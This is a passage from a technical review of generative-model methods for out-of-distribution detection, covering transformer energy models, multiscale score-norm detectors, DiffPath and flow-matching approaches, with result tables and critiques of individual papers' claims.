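*Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) tested scalar energy as an OOD score on ImageNet. Its transformer energy model, TEM, takes an image compressed by a pretrained autoencoder and outputs its energy $E(x)$. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. The model produces these by repeatedly stepping towards lower energy and adding a little random noise. Nobody can compute the constant that would normalize $e^{-E}$ into a density, but it is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

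The baselines were the image generators DiT, SiT and SiT+REPA. SiT+REPA is a version of SiT trained to align its internal features with those of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. DiT predicts noise, and its score was the one-step residual $\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\|^2$ at timestep 350. SiT predicts a velocity between noise and data, so Lee and colleagues used the matching velocity residual. Every method used one forward pass. The ID set was the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

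| Model | iNaturalist | Textures | Places365 | SUN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEM | 0.904 | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.640 | 0.717 |
| DiT | 0.777 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| SiT | 0.733 | 0.426 | 0.621 | 0.513 | 0.573 |
| SiT+REPA | 0.780 | 0.438 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.549 |

TEM had the best average, and its only loss was to DiT on Places365, a set of scene photographs. All three residuals fell below 0.5 on Textures, so they gave close-ups of surfaces more familiar scores than ImageNet photographs.

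But these baselines are weak. A residual from one noise level and one noise draw takes about the least compute of any score a diffusion model can give. The experiment didn't include Path Energy or any other score that combines noise levels, so it doesn't show whether scalar energy would beat those scores.

TEM's training also uses DINOv2 features, which could explain part of its lead. Lee and colleagues included SiT+REPA to check this, and its poor results suggest that alignment alone is not enough. But the check is incomplete because TEM computes its energy directly from the aligned features, whereas SiT+REPA outputs a velocity, whose residual may reflect little of what the features contain.

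### Score-function norms at several noise levels

The first detector to use the size of the score function at many noise levels was multiscale score matching analysis (MSMA), which Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced. They began with the norm of the score function at a single, very low noise level. Since

$$\|\nabla\log p(x)\| = \frac{\|\nabla p(x)\|}{p(x)},$$

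a low density in the denominator should make the norm large. The argument fails wherever the density is also flat, because the numerator is then small as well. *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey, likewise notes that the norm measures how steeply the density changes and does not rise or fall strictly with the density itself.

Adding noise helps because it blurs the density, and a wide enough blur gives even a flat region a slope towards the ID data. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example. The ID data form a large peak at 10, one group of outliers lies in a sparse region around 30, and another sits on a small bump at 50. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the points near 30 already have a clear slope towards the ID peak, but those on the bump have almost none, so they look like ID points. With $\sigma = 10$, the bump flattens out, but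 the ID peak doesn't spread far enough to produce a slope at 50 until $\sigma = 20$. At that noise level, the score norms of points between 10 and 30 overlap with those of ID points, so no single level works for every outlier.

MSMA therefore keeps the whole list of norms. It multiplies each score-function norm by $\sigma$, which makes it the size of the predicted noise:

$$v(x) = \big(\|\hat\varepsilon(x,\sigma_1)\|,\ \dots,\ \|\hat\varepsilon(x,\sigma_L)\|\big).$$

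The standard version uses $L = 10$ noise levels, spaced geometrically from $\sigma = 1$ down to $0.01$, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The formula applies an ID-trained network to the image $x$ without adding noise. Since $\hat\varepsilon(x,\sigma) = (x - D(x,\sigma))/\sigma$, each entry measures how much of the image the denoiser removes when it treats the input as having noise level $\sigma$. Together, the entries roughly show how much unexpected detail the image contains at each scale.

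A second, much smaller model then learns where the ID vectors lie. For this model, Mahmood and colleagues tried a Gaussian mixture, a normalizing flow (an invertible network that estimates density) and the distance to the nearest ID vectors. All three flag unusually small norms as well as unusually large ones.

| ID against OOD | Gaussian mixture | Flow | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
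| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.693 |

FashionMNIST contains small grey images of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The lowest noise level alone could not separate the two datasets. Using ten levels worked better, and far better than raw likelihood, which scored 0.089. The result was still well below the 0.994 reported for a tuned likelihood-ratio method, but Mahmood and colleagues could not reproduce that figure with the published code.

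With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, MSMA also scored 0.999 or higher on several sets of cropped and shrunken photographs, including TinyImageNet. These scores probably come from differences in sharpness rather than content, because TinyImageNet's content is similar to that of CIFAR-100, and MSMA scored only 0.615 on CIFAR-100 when Heng and colleagues later reran it.

The medical test used brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 as the ID set. With the Gaussian mixture, the AUROC was 0.999 for one-year-olds, 0.997 for two-year-olds, 0.961 for four-year-olds and 0.950 for six-year-olds. The decline with age fits the brain's gradual development. But the younger children's scans came from a different research project, so differences between scanners may also have raised the AUROC.

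Performance was poor with only the largest noise level, inadequate with three levels, and roughly constant with ten or more. Raising the largest noise level above $\sigma = 1$ did not help. The levels are hard to choose because the right ones depend on the outliers. A follow-up, *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), trains over a continuous range of noise instead of a fixed list, so the user can pick the levels at test time.

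### Perturbation resilience

Shin and colleagues proposed a related score in 2023, which Rouzoumka and colleagues describe as a measure of robustness to perturbation. One way to measure this robustness is to add a little noise to an input and measure how closely one step along the score function restores it. That step ends at $D(x_\sigma,\sigma)$, so the remaining error is the one-step residual from the previous section, at a small noise level.

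For an ID input, the denoising step removes mostly the added noise, so the result is close to the original input. For an input at some distance from the ID data, the step also moves it towards that data, so it does not return to where it started. The method can therefore detect inputs outside the region where the ID data concentrate. However, a smooth OOD image that the denoiser restores easily would count as resilient, for the same reason that pixel reconstruction error is low on SVHN.

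### Path Energy and Dynamics Energy

UFCOD, the detector in *Geometry over Density*, reduces the list of norms to a sum and adds a second number for how the predictions change. It uses one frozen diffusion model, trained on CelebA faces, for every task. For an input $x$ it works as follows:

1. Add noise to $x$ at $T = 10$ levels, using the same Gaussian draw $\varepsilon$ each time.
2. Run the network once per level to get the predictions $\hat\varepsilon_1,\dots,\hat\varepsilon_T$.
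3. Compute the Path Energy $f_1$ and the Dynamics Energy $f_2$:

$$f_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat\varepsilon_t\|^2, \qquad f_2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\hat\varepsilon_{t+1}-\hat\varepsilon_t\|^2 .$$

The shared noise draw matters for Dynamics Energy. With a fresh draw at every level, neighbouring predictions would differ mainly because the noise itself differed, which would contribute up to $2d$ to each term whatever the image. With a shared draw, $\hat\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon + (x-D_t)/\sigma_t$, where $D_t$ is the denoised image at level $t$, and the draw cancels in the difference:

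$$\hat\varepsilon_{t+1}-\hat\varepsilon_t = \frac{x-D_{t+1}}{\sigma_{t+1}} - \frac{x-D_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Dynamics Energy thus measures how the scaled reconstruction residual changes with the noise level, so it is closely related to the one-step scores in the previous section.

*Geometry over Density* interprets the two energies through the Sobolev norm, which measures a function's size and its smoothness together. Replacing each $\hat\varepsilon_t$ by the score function gives, approximately,

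$$f_1 + \lambda f_2 \;\approx\; \int_0^T \Big(\|\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\|^2 + \big\|\tfrac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\big\|^2\Big)\,dt,$$

with $\lambda = 1$. On this reading, a familiar input should have a small score function that changes smoothly as noise increases.

The match is loose because Path Energy weights each squared score function by the noise variance, which the integral leaves out. Halving the spacing between noise levels also roughly doubles $f_1$ and halves $f_2$, which changes the balance between them. The detector never computes the combined norm, since it treats $f_1$ and $f_2$ as separate coordinates.

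The paper also gives a statistical argument for using squared quantities. It models the noise predictions as Gaussian with mean zero and assumes that OOD inputs change only their variance. The average square is then the most precise unbiased estimate of that variance, because it attains the Cramér–Rao bound. This supports Path Energy, but under the same assumptions $f_1$ already contains all the information in the predictions about the variance, so the argument gives no reason to add $f_2$.

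The experiments support the choice of squares more directly. The two squared features averaged 0.908 across the CIFAR-10 and SVHN tasks, compared with 0.606 for the corresponding sums of raw values, 0.655 for sums of cubes and 0.874 for all six features together.

### Detection from about 100 reference images

To set up a new task, UFCOD stores the features of 80 to 150 unlabelled ID images. It picks them by facility location, a method that chooses points so that every ID image has a stored one nearby. The OOD score of an input with features $f = (f_1, f_2)$ is a soft version of its distance to the nearest stored point:

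$$s(f) = -T_s\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp\!\big(-\|f-f_i\|/T_s\big), \qquad T_s = 0.5 .$$

The final step subtracts the mean score of the reference images and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. This does not change AUROC, but it lets an engineer use the same threshold for different tasks.

The sum inside the logarithm is proportional to a kernel density estimate with an exponential kernel instead of a Gaussian one. This makes $s(f)$ a calibrated OOD score of the kind described earlier, computed over two features, although the paper presents it as a geometric alternative to density estimation. The paper's comparison of scoring rules also gives little support for this distinction. With the same six features, a Gaussian mixture averaged 0.839 over four pairs and nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.837. The soft distance reached 0.869, but it used two features instead of six, so the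 gain may come from the features.

The main results, all from the CelebA-trained model, average 0.937 over twelve pairs:

| ID set | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.951 | 0.965 | – | 0.547 | 0.883 |
| SVHN | – | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 |
| CelebA | 1.000 | – | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

The four results in the bottom row are not cross-domain, because the ID set there is the model's own training set. The average over the six pairs that do not involve CelebA is 0.883. The result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is close to chance, and the paper lists near-OOD data as a limitation.

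The paper's discussion gives different numbers for some of these results (0.881 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.774 against CIFAR-100 and 0.954 against Textures), so individual results may be off by several points or more.

With about 100 reference images, the detector reached 97% of its full-data performance, which is plausible for a density over just two features. However, facility location has to choose the reference images from a larger pool, so a user with exactly 100 images could not benefit from it. The loss would be small, since replacing it with random selection lowered the average in the paper's ablation only from 0.878 to 0.868.

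### Do OOD inputs always have higher energy?

*Geometry over Density* also claims, in its third proposition, that for a model trained on the ID data, expected Path Energy and Dynamics Energy are higher for inputs at some distance from those data than for ID inputs, and that the gap grows with distance. The paper reasons that the score function points towards the ID data and grows in magnitude with distance from them, while predictions on unfamiliar inputs fluctuate from one noise level to the next. It then extends the claim to frozen models trained on other data, saying that OOD inputs have elevated energy "regardless of the specific domain".

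The extension cannot hold for every task, because a dataset's average energy under a frozen model is the same whether the dataset is ID or OOD. The benchmark tests both CIFAR-10 against SVHN and SVHN against CIFAR-10, and the claim fails for whichever task uses the dataset with the higher average energy as ID.

The paper's own measurements also contradict the original proposition:

| Dataset, CelebA-trained model | Mean Path Energy | Mean Dynamics Energy |
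|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.62 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.21 | 2.15 |
| SVHN | 3.87 | 1.89 |

CelebA has the highest energies, although it should have the lowest because the model was trained on it. The values must have been rescaled, since ten predictions with 3072 entries each would sum to roughly 30,000, but the order still holds if all three datasets share one scale. There is some reason to doubt this table, because the reported AUROC for CelebA against SVHN is 1.000. The standard deviations of Path Energy are 2.31 for CelebA and 1.24 for SVHN, so the two distributions should overlap heavily.

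Shoushtari and colleagues provide independent evidence by plotting the distributions of two similar statistics, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The first is the square root of the summed squared noise predictions, and the second is the same quantity computed from the predictions' rate of change. SVHN images get lower values than CIFAR-10 images on both, while CIFAR-100 overlaps almost completely with CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that the order of ID and OOD values depends on the dataset and the noise scale.

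The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | *Geometry over Density* | Shoushtari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | CelebA | presumably CIFAR-10, the ID set |
| Noise levels | ten | not stated |
| Path | random noising, one shared draw | not stated; the statistics come from a method with a deterministic path |
| SVHN compared with CIFAR-10 | lower | lower |
| Stated conclusion | OOD is always higher | the order varies |

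SVHN has lower energy than CIFAR-10 with both models, so there is no conflict between the measurements for these differences to explain. Only the general claim in *Geometry over Density* is inconsistent with the measurements.

A short calculation shows why SVHN can come out lower. Expanding the one-step residual and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\varepsilon\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\cdot\hat\varepsilon] - d .$$

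The first term on the right is the reconstruction error divided by $\sigma^2$, which is often lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 because house numbers are easy to denoise. The second term measures how closely the predicted noise aligns with the true noise. If that alignment is similar for the two datasets, their energies are in the same reversed order as their reconstruction errors. For Gaussian data, OOD inputs that vary less than the ID data in every direction have lower average energy than ID inputs, whether they are noised randomly or with the probability-flow ODE.

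Whether OOD inputs have higher energy than ID inputs can depend on the noise level. At low noise they do, because an input at distance $\Delta$ from all ID data gets a noise prediction of size at least about $\Delta/\sigma$, which can become very large. At high noise they may not, even when they are well away from the data. In the earlier example with ID data on two parallel sheets, OOD points midway between the sheets have higher energy than ID points at low noise but lower energy at high noise. A sum over ten noise levels combines both cases, so whether it is higher for OOD or ID points depends on which levels contribute most.

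Heng and colleagues had already avoided assuming whether ID or OOD inputs have larger norms. They start from a theorem that expresses the divergence between two datasets through the squared difference between their score functions. They infer from it only that ID and OOD norms should differ, so they fit a density to the ID values. The norms may still be equal, because vectors that point in different directions can have the same length. Rouzoumka and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, whose expected squared score-function norm is $d/\sigma^2$ wherever its centre lies. This example applies less to detectors that use one fixed model for both datasets, because a model of the Gaussian centred at zero assigns larger norms, on average, to data from a shifted copy.

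UFCOD's detection results do not depend on the disputed claim, because its soft distance flags low energies as readily as high ones. *Geometry over Density* describes its analysis as intuition rather than a formal guarantee, and lists what a rigorous proof would need: explicit bounds on the error of the learned score function for OOD inputs, an account of how the separation depends on the noise schedule, and a geometric description of the region where the ID data lie. These would not be enough to prove the proposition as stated, because the order is reversed in the two-sheet example even with an exact score function. A correct version would also need to restrict the noise levels or the kinds of OOD data it covers.

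## The shape of the probability-flow path

The energy scores evaluate an input at one noise level at a time. A path score integrates the probability-flow ODE from the clean input to noise, and measures how fast the input moves and how quickly its velocity changes along the way. Heng and colleagues introduced this idea with DiffPath (Diffusion Paths). UFCOD's two energies are similar to DiffPath's statistics, but are computed on randomly noised copies of the input instead of along the path.

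### DiffPath step by step

The ODE $dx/d\sigma = \hat\varepsilon(x,\sigma)$ has a simple approximate solution. Start from the clean image at a noise level near zero, and repeatedly step in the direction of the current noise prediction:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + (\sigma_{n+1}-\sigma_n)\,\hat\varepsilon(x_n,\sigma_n).$$

Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), a standard way of generating images, take the same kind of step in the opposite direction, from noise to image. Running the steps from image to noise is therefore called DDIM inversion. It adds no random noise, so the same image always gives the same path.

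DiffPath uses the path as follows:

1. Run DDIM inversion, normally with ten steps, and store the noise prediction $\hat\varepsilon_t$ at each step.
2. Treat the size of $\hat\varepsilon_t$ as the path's rate of change, since the prediction is the velocity.
3. Subtract neighbouring predictions and divide by the timestep between them. The result, $\partial_t\hat\varepsilon_t \approx (\hat\varepsilon_{t+\Delta t}-\hat\varepsilon_t)/\Delta t$, measures the path's curvature.
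4. Condense these vectors into one number or six.
5. Fit a density to the numbers from the ID training images, and flag inputs whose numbers have low density.

The one-statistic version, DiffPath-1D, keeps only the curvature:

$$S_{1D}(x) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\partial_t\hat\varepsilon_t\|^2}.$$

Its density model is a KDE with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 5. DiffPath-6D keeps both quantities and sums their entries raised to the first, second and third powers. With $\langle v\rangle_p = \sum_i v_i^p$, the six numbers are

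$$\Big(\sum_t\langle\hat\varepsilon_t\rangle_1,\ \sum_t\langle\hat\varepsilon_t\rangle_2,\ \sum_t\langle\hat\varepsilon_t\rangle_3,\ \sum_t\langle\partial_t\hat\varepsilon_t\rangle_1,\ \sum_t\langle\partial_t\hat\varepsilon_t\rangle_2,\ \sum_t\langle\partial_t\hat\varepsilon_t\rangle_3\Big).$$

A Gaussian mixture models their joint density. Heng and colleagues tried several numbers of components (such as 50 and 100) and several covariance forms, but do not say how they chose among them. If they chose by AUROC, they used OOD data to do so.

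The odd powers preserve signs, which the one-statistic version discards. If an image's pixel values run from −1 to 1, reversing their signs gives a photographic negative. The negative's path is roughly the mirror image of the original's, with the same speeds and curvature. So DiffPath-1D scored 0.500 at separating CIFAR-10 images from their negatives, while DiffPath-6D scored 0.994.

The finite difference in step 3 approximates the whole derivative of the velocity along the path. That derivative has three terms: two Jacobian-vector products, which take a lot of computation, and a partial derivative with respect to time. Heng and colleagues describe their finite difference as an estimate of the partial derivative alone, and find it surprising that this is enough. But the two predictions come from different points on the path as well as different times, so their difference also includes the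 two terms that the method was meant to leave out.

### Why the paths should differ

The theoretical argument starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they are identical. Let $p$ and $q$ be two data distributions, and let $\hat\varepsilon_p$ and $\hat\varepsilon_q$ be the ideal noise predictions for each. In the present notation, the theorem in the DiffPath paper is

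$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\sigma}\big\|\hat\varepsilon_p(x,\sigma)-\hat\varepsilon_q(x,\sigma)\big\|^2\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\sigma_{\max}}\|\,q_{\sigma_{\max}}).$$

(The printed version divides by the noise standard deviation, but its proof requires the variance.) The last term is close to zero because heavy noise turns both distributions into nearly the same Gaussian. Two different datasets must therefore have different ideal predictions at some point in the diffusion process.

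The theorem does not determine which dataset has the larger norms, so DiffPath needs a two-sided test, which its fitted density provides. A wider gap between the theorem and the detector is that the integral compares two networks at the same point, while DiffPath runs one network on different inputs. Using that network for both $\hat\varepsilon_p$ and $\hat\varepsilon_q$ makes the integral zero for any pair of datasets.

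The case for a single model is therefore empirical. Heng and colleagues ran DDIM inversion with ImageNet and CelebA models on images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. Nearly all of these images were new to the models, yet most paths ended in something close to Gaussian noise, though some end points kept visible traces of the original image. The learned velocity is thus usable well beyond the training data, but a noise-like end point is weak evidence that the path to it was right.

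The second argument uses optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another while minimising the total squared distance moved. Earlier work proved that DDIM follows the optimal map when the data are Gaussian, and found numerical signs that it does so for images. The DiffPath paper works through an example with two Gaussians with means $a_0$ and $a_1$ and identity covariance. In coordinates that shrink the image as noise grows, the path for distribution $i$ has velocity $-a_i e^{-t}$, so its speed and the size of its acceleration are both $\|a_i\|e^{-t}$. Heng and colleagues conclude that the statistics separate further as the two distributions move apart.

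That conclusion does not follow in general, because the size depends on each mean's distance from the origin, not on the distance between the means. Distributions centred at $a$ and $-a$ get identical values however far apart they are. The example also uses a separate model for each distribution. If one model, trained on the first Gaussian, is used for both, every input moves with velocity $-a_0e^{-t}$, so the speeds cannot be used to tell the distributions apart.

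DiffPath can still work in this example because it records the noise prediction, which in these shrinking coordinates is not the same as the velocity. For an input $x$ the prediction is

$$\hat\varepsilon_t = \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,(x-a_0),$$

and its size grows with the distance between the input and the mean of the model's training data. If the model comes from a third dataset, the ID inputs may be the ones that lie further away, which is another reason for a two-sided test.

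### Original results and ablations

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with a model trained on ImageNet, the rate of change alone gave an AUROC of 0.856 and the curvature alone gave 0.965. Over more pairs, neither version of DiffPath was uniformly better:

| ID against OOD | 1D, ImageNet model | 6D, ImageNet model | 1D, CelebA model | 6D, CelebA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.965 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
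| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.394 | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.685 | 0.841 | 0.688 | 0.923 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.939 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.666 | 1.000 |
| Average over twelve pairs | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.822 | 0.931 |

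The value of 0.394 shows that a two-sided test can still fall below chance. CelebA's curvature values must lie where CIFAR-10's are most common, so the fitted density tends to be higher for faces than for CIFAR-10's own test images. No threshold or sign convention chosen in advance can fix this, and only another statistic can help. The six-number version raised the result to chance.

MSMA, which uses only the norms of the score function at ten fixed noise levels, averaged 0.945 in the same comparison, but it used a separate model for each ID set, while DiffPath used one model throughout. DiffPath's main advantage in these results is avoiding retraining. The results do not show that following the path separates datasets better than using norms at fixed noise levels.

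Solving the ODE more accurately made detection slightly worse on average. With the CelebA model, DiffPath-6D averaged 0.929 with five steps, 0.931 with ten, 0.919 with 25 and 0.910 with 50. The drop was larger on SVHN against CIFAR-10, from 0.955 with five steps to 0.853 with 50, although SVHN against CelebA improved from 0.940 to 0.996. Detection therefore seems to depend on more than the exact path. Coarse steps produce errors that differ between datasets, and on some pairs those errors may help, as they probably do in the ODEED method for satellite images.

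Image resizing had a much larger effect in an ablation. The ImageNet model takes 64×64 images. Enlarging 32×32 CIFAR-10 images to that size blurs them, while shrinking CelebA images leaves them sharp, so a detector can separate the two by blur. With this naive resizing, CIFAR-10 against CelebA scored 0.999. When Heng and colleagues first shrank CelebA to 32×32 and then enlarged both sets, the score fell to 0.502, and the average over twelve pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850.

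Near-OOD results were mixed. Heng and colleagues compared DiffPath-6D with four detectors built on trained classifiers, using two tasks from the OpenOOD benchmark. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as OOD, DiffPath averaged 0.607, while the best classifier-based method reached 0.907. With TinyImageNet as ID and two other collections of photographs as OOD, DiffPath scored 0.845 and the best classifier-based method 0.818. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with the images scaled down, so the ImageNet model's training data probably included the ID images, which would have helped DiffPath in the second task.

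### Medical images with five evaluations

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, shortened the path to five steps. Their detector reduces it to a single number and fits a KDE to the ID values. The printed formula is

$$S(x) = \Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{5}\hat\varepsilon_t\Big\|^p + \Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{5}\partial_t\hat\varepsilon_t\Big\|^p, \qquad p = 3,$$

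where the bars denote the $p$-norm. DiffPath takes sizes first and then adds them up, whereas this formula adds the vectors before taking their size. Successive finite differences cancel when added, so with equal timesteps the second term depends only on the first and last predictions. A path whose velocity changed and then changed back would get the same value as one whose velocity stayed constant.

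The tests covered six datasets of blood cells, skin lesions, colon tissue, kidney cells and chest X-rays. Near-OOD images came from held-out classes in the same dataset, such as diseased scans when the in-distribution scans were healthy, and far-OOD images came from the other datasets. Detectors with pretrained, frozen diffusion models averaged 0.833 on near-OOD tasks and 0.937 on far-OOD tasks. A diffusion reconstruction method with 100 network evaluations averaged 0.758 on near-OOD tasks and 0.774 on far-OOD tasks. It took 940 milliseconds, compared with 55 for the path detector.

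The path detector's lead over the strongest earlier method, an energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers, is much smaller than it appears from the averages. The energy-based model has results for only four of the six datasets. On those four, it averages 0.798 and 0.979, while the path detector averages 0.809 and 0.978. On kidney cells, the path detector's near-OOD result was only 0.646, against 0.834 for the energy-based model.

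A model trained on ImageNet scored only 0.597 on the blood-cell near-OOD task and 0.456 on pneumonia, while a model trained on colon tissue scored 0.896 and 0.868 on the same tasks. When Abdi and colleagues trained models on healthy blood cells instead, they needed about 10,000 images to approach the colon-tissue model's result on the blood-cell task. A model trained on all the colour datasets pooled together scored only 0.775 on that task. For a hospital with few scans, a frozen model trained on a related kind of image looks like a better option than training a new one.

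### Replacing predictions with prediction errors

*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025 workshop paper) presents DiffPathV2, which keeps six statistics but computes them from the squared error between predicted and true noise. It also weights each pixel by one minus the local structural similarity (SSIM) between the input and the sum of the noise predictions. SSIM measures how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern, so pixels count least where the summed predictions still resemble the input. With CelebA as the source dataset, DiffPathV2 had the best average among the methods tested and improved on DiffPath for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

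The paper describes two ways of generating the path, and the error measures something different in each. The text uses random noising, which makes the error the one-step reconstruction residual divided by the noise level, with the same bias towards images that are easy to denoise. The algorithm uses DDIM inversion, which adds no noise, so there is no true noise to compare with. One could substitute the displacement so far divided by the noise level, $(x_\sigma - x)/\sigma$, which equals the average velocity up to that point. The error would then measure how much the current velocity differs from that average, so the statistic would be a genuine path score.

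### Protein–ligand complexes

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) applied path statistics to complexes of a protein and a bound small molecule, the ligand. Their diffusion model adds noise to the atoms' positions and to a numerical code for each atom or amino-acid type. They trained it on 10,510 complexes and held out seven protein families as OOD data.

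Likelihood alone worked for most families but failed on carbonic anhydrases. These complexes have small, simple ligands, and the model gave them higher likelihoods than its training data. Graber and colleagues therefore added 18 path statistics to the log-likelihood. These include how far the path deviates from a direct route, how unevenly the velocity is spread over time, how strongly the velocity depends on the exact position, and the mean acceleration.

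The detector uses OOD examples, although the paper describes the method as unsupervised. Only the diffusion model's training is unsupervised. For each held-out family, Graber and colleagues reduce the 19 numbers to 15 principal components and fit two KDEs, one to ID complexes and one to calibration complexes from the OOD family. The OOD score is the log of the ratio between the two densities. Because the detector is a classifier with examples of the kind of input it must find, its task is easier than DiffPath's.

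| Test set | Path detector | Best detector on encoder features |
|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 0.922 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 0.728 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.939 | 0.659 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| Protein kinases | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 0.754 | 0.721 |
| CASF2016, a moderate shift | 0.708 | 0.554 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 0.919 |

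The right-hand column shows detectors that use features from GEMS, a network that predicts how strongly a ligand binds. These detectors learned only from ID complexes, though the table reports the best of the five detectors for each family. The path detector still did worse on two families, including transporter proteins, where the gap was wide.

Its success on carbonic anhydrases is also less surprising because a KDE fitted to other members of that family would associate unusually high likelihood with the family. The ID complexes in the test came from the diffusion model's training data, so some of the separation may be between complexes the model trained on and new ones. A fairer test of the path statistics would fit one density to held-out ID complexes, without any OOD examples.

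### Flow-matching models

Many newer generators use flow matching in place of diffusion. Training mixes a noise sample $z$ and a data point $y$ along a straight line,

$$x_t = (1-t)z + ty,$$

and teaches a network $v(x_t,t)$ to predict the line's velocity, $y-z$. Time here runs from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. If the resulting paths were perfectly straight with constant speed, their acceleration would be zero for every input, and a curvature statistic would have nothing to measure. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, argue on these grounds that DiffPath is incompatible with flow matching. They add that smooth networks send unfamiliar inputs along paths as direct as those of familiar ones.

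This objection is too strong for the basic form of the method. The training lines cross, and at each crossing the network learns an average velocity, which bends the paths, as Tsakonas and colleagues acknowledge. If training pairs noise and data at random, dividing $x_t$ by $t$ and setting $\sigma = (1-t)/t$ turns the ideal flow into the probability-flow ODE exactly. One could therefore compute DiffPath's statistics from such a model after this change of variables. The objection is stronger when training deliberately straightens the paths, for example by pairing each noise sample with a nearby data point.

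The speed along a path can be informative even when its curvature is not. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Kinetic Energy Perspective of Flow Matching*, computed the kinetic energy of each generated image's path, defined as half the time integral of the squared velocity. On CIFAR-10, this energy had a rank correlation of −0.65 with the local density of training images, measured on simple colour and texture features. On ImageNet, the correlation was about −0.4. High-energy paths therefore tend to end where training images are sparse. The images were the model's own samples, so the experiment does not test whether the energy can detect out-of-distribution inputs.

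Tsakonas and colleagues train flows that map an input to an output, such as a temperature map to a forecast for six hours later. Their method, Diverging Flows, makes the flow deviate from a straight path when the input is OOD. During training, it creates invalid inputs, either by adversarial search or by distorting valid ones, and penalises the network unless the velocity for an invalid input differs from the straight-line velocity by a set margin in both size and direction. At test time, the OOD score is the path's total distance from the straight line between its ends.

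The forecasting model was tested on maps with artificial hot spots in cold regions. A second model redraws MNIST digits in the style of SVHN, and its OOD inputs were clothing images from FashionMNIST and handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST.

| Method | Hot spots | Clothing | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching, distance from straight line | 0.599 | 0.527 | 0.513 |
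| Diverging Flows, adversarial search | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.860 |
| Diverging Flows, distorted inputs | 0.733 | 0.987 | 0.892 |
| DiffPath-6D | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.929 |
| DiffPath-1D | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.863 |

DiffPath-6D was best on all three tasks, but it ran on a separate diffusion model trained on the valid inputs. Diverging Flows gets its score from the model that makes the prediction, with about 0.8% overhead, which is useful if the system has no room for a second network. The near-chance score in the first row is computed from the output's path as it forms from noise, with the questionable input used only as side information. DiffPath instead sends the questionable input itself along the path, so the first row does not show that DiffPath fails on flow-matching models.

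*Flow Mismatching* (Chen, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight line from random noise $z$ to the test image $y$ instead of following the learned path. It measures how far the network's velocity at points on the line differs from $y-z$. By default it uses ten noise draws and ten time points, or 100 evaluations per image. For each pixel and time, it keeps the smallest squared difference over the draws, so a pixel gets a high value only when every draw gives a large difference. It then averages these values over time with weight $t^2$ to produce a map of likely defects.

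Despite its geometric description, this is close to a reconstruction score. The network's velocity implies a noise estimate $\hat z = x_t - t\,v(x_t,t)$, and

$$t^2\,\|v(x_t,t)-(y-z)\|^2 = \|\hat z - z\|^2 .$$

The weighted discrepancy is therefore the squared error of the noise prediction. Chen and colleagues show that its average is the uncertainty that remains for a denoiser specialised in the test images, plus a term for the difference between the two score functions. *DUO* derives the same division into difficulty and mismatch for reconstruction error, so an OOD image that is easy to denoise could again get a low score.

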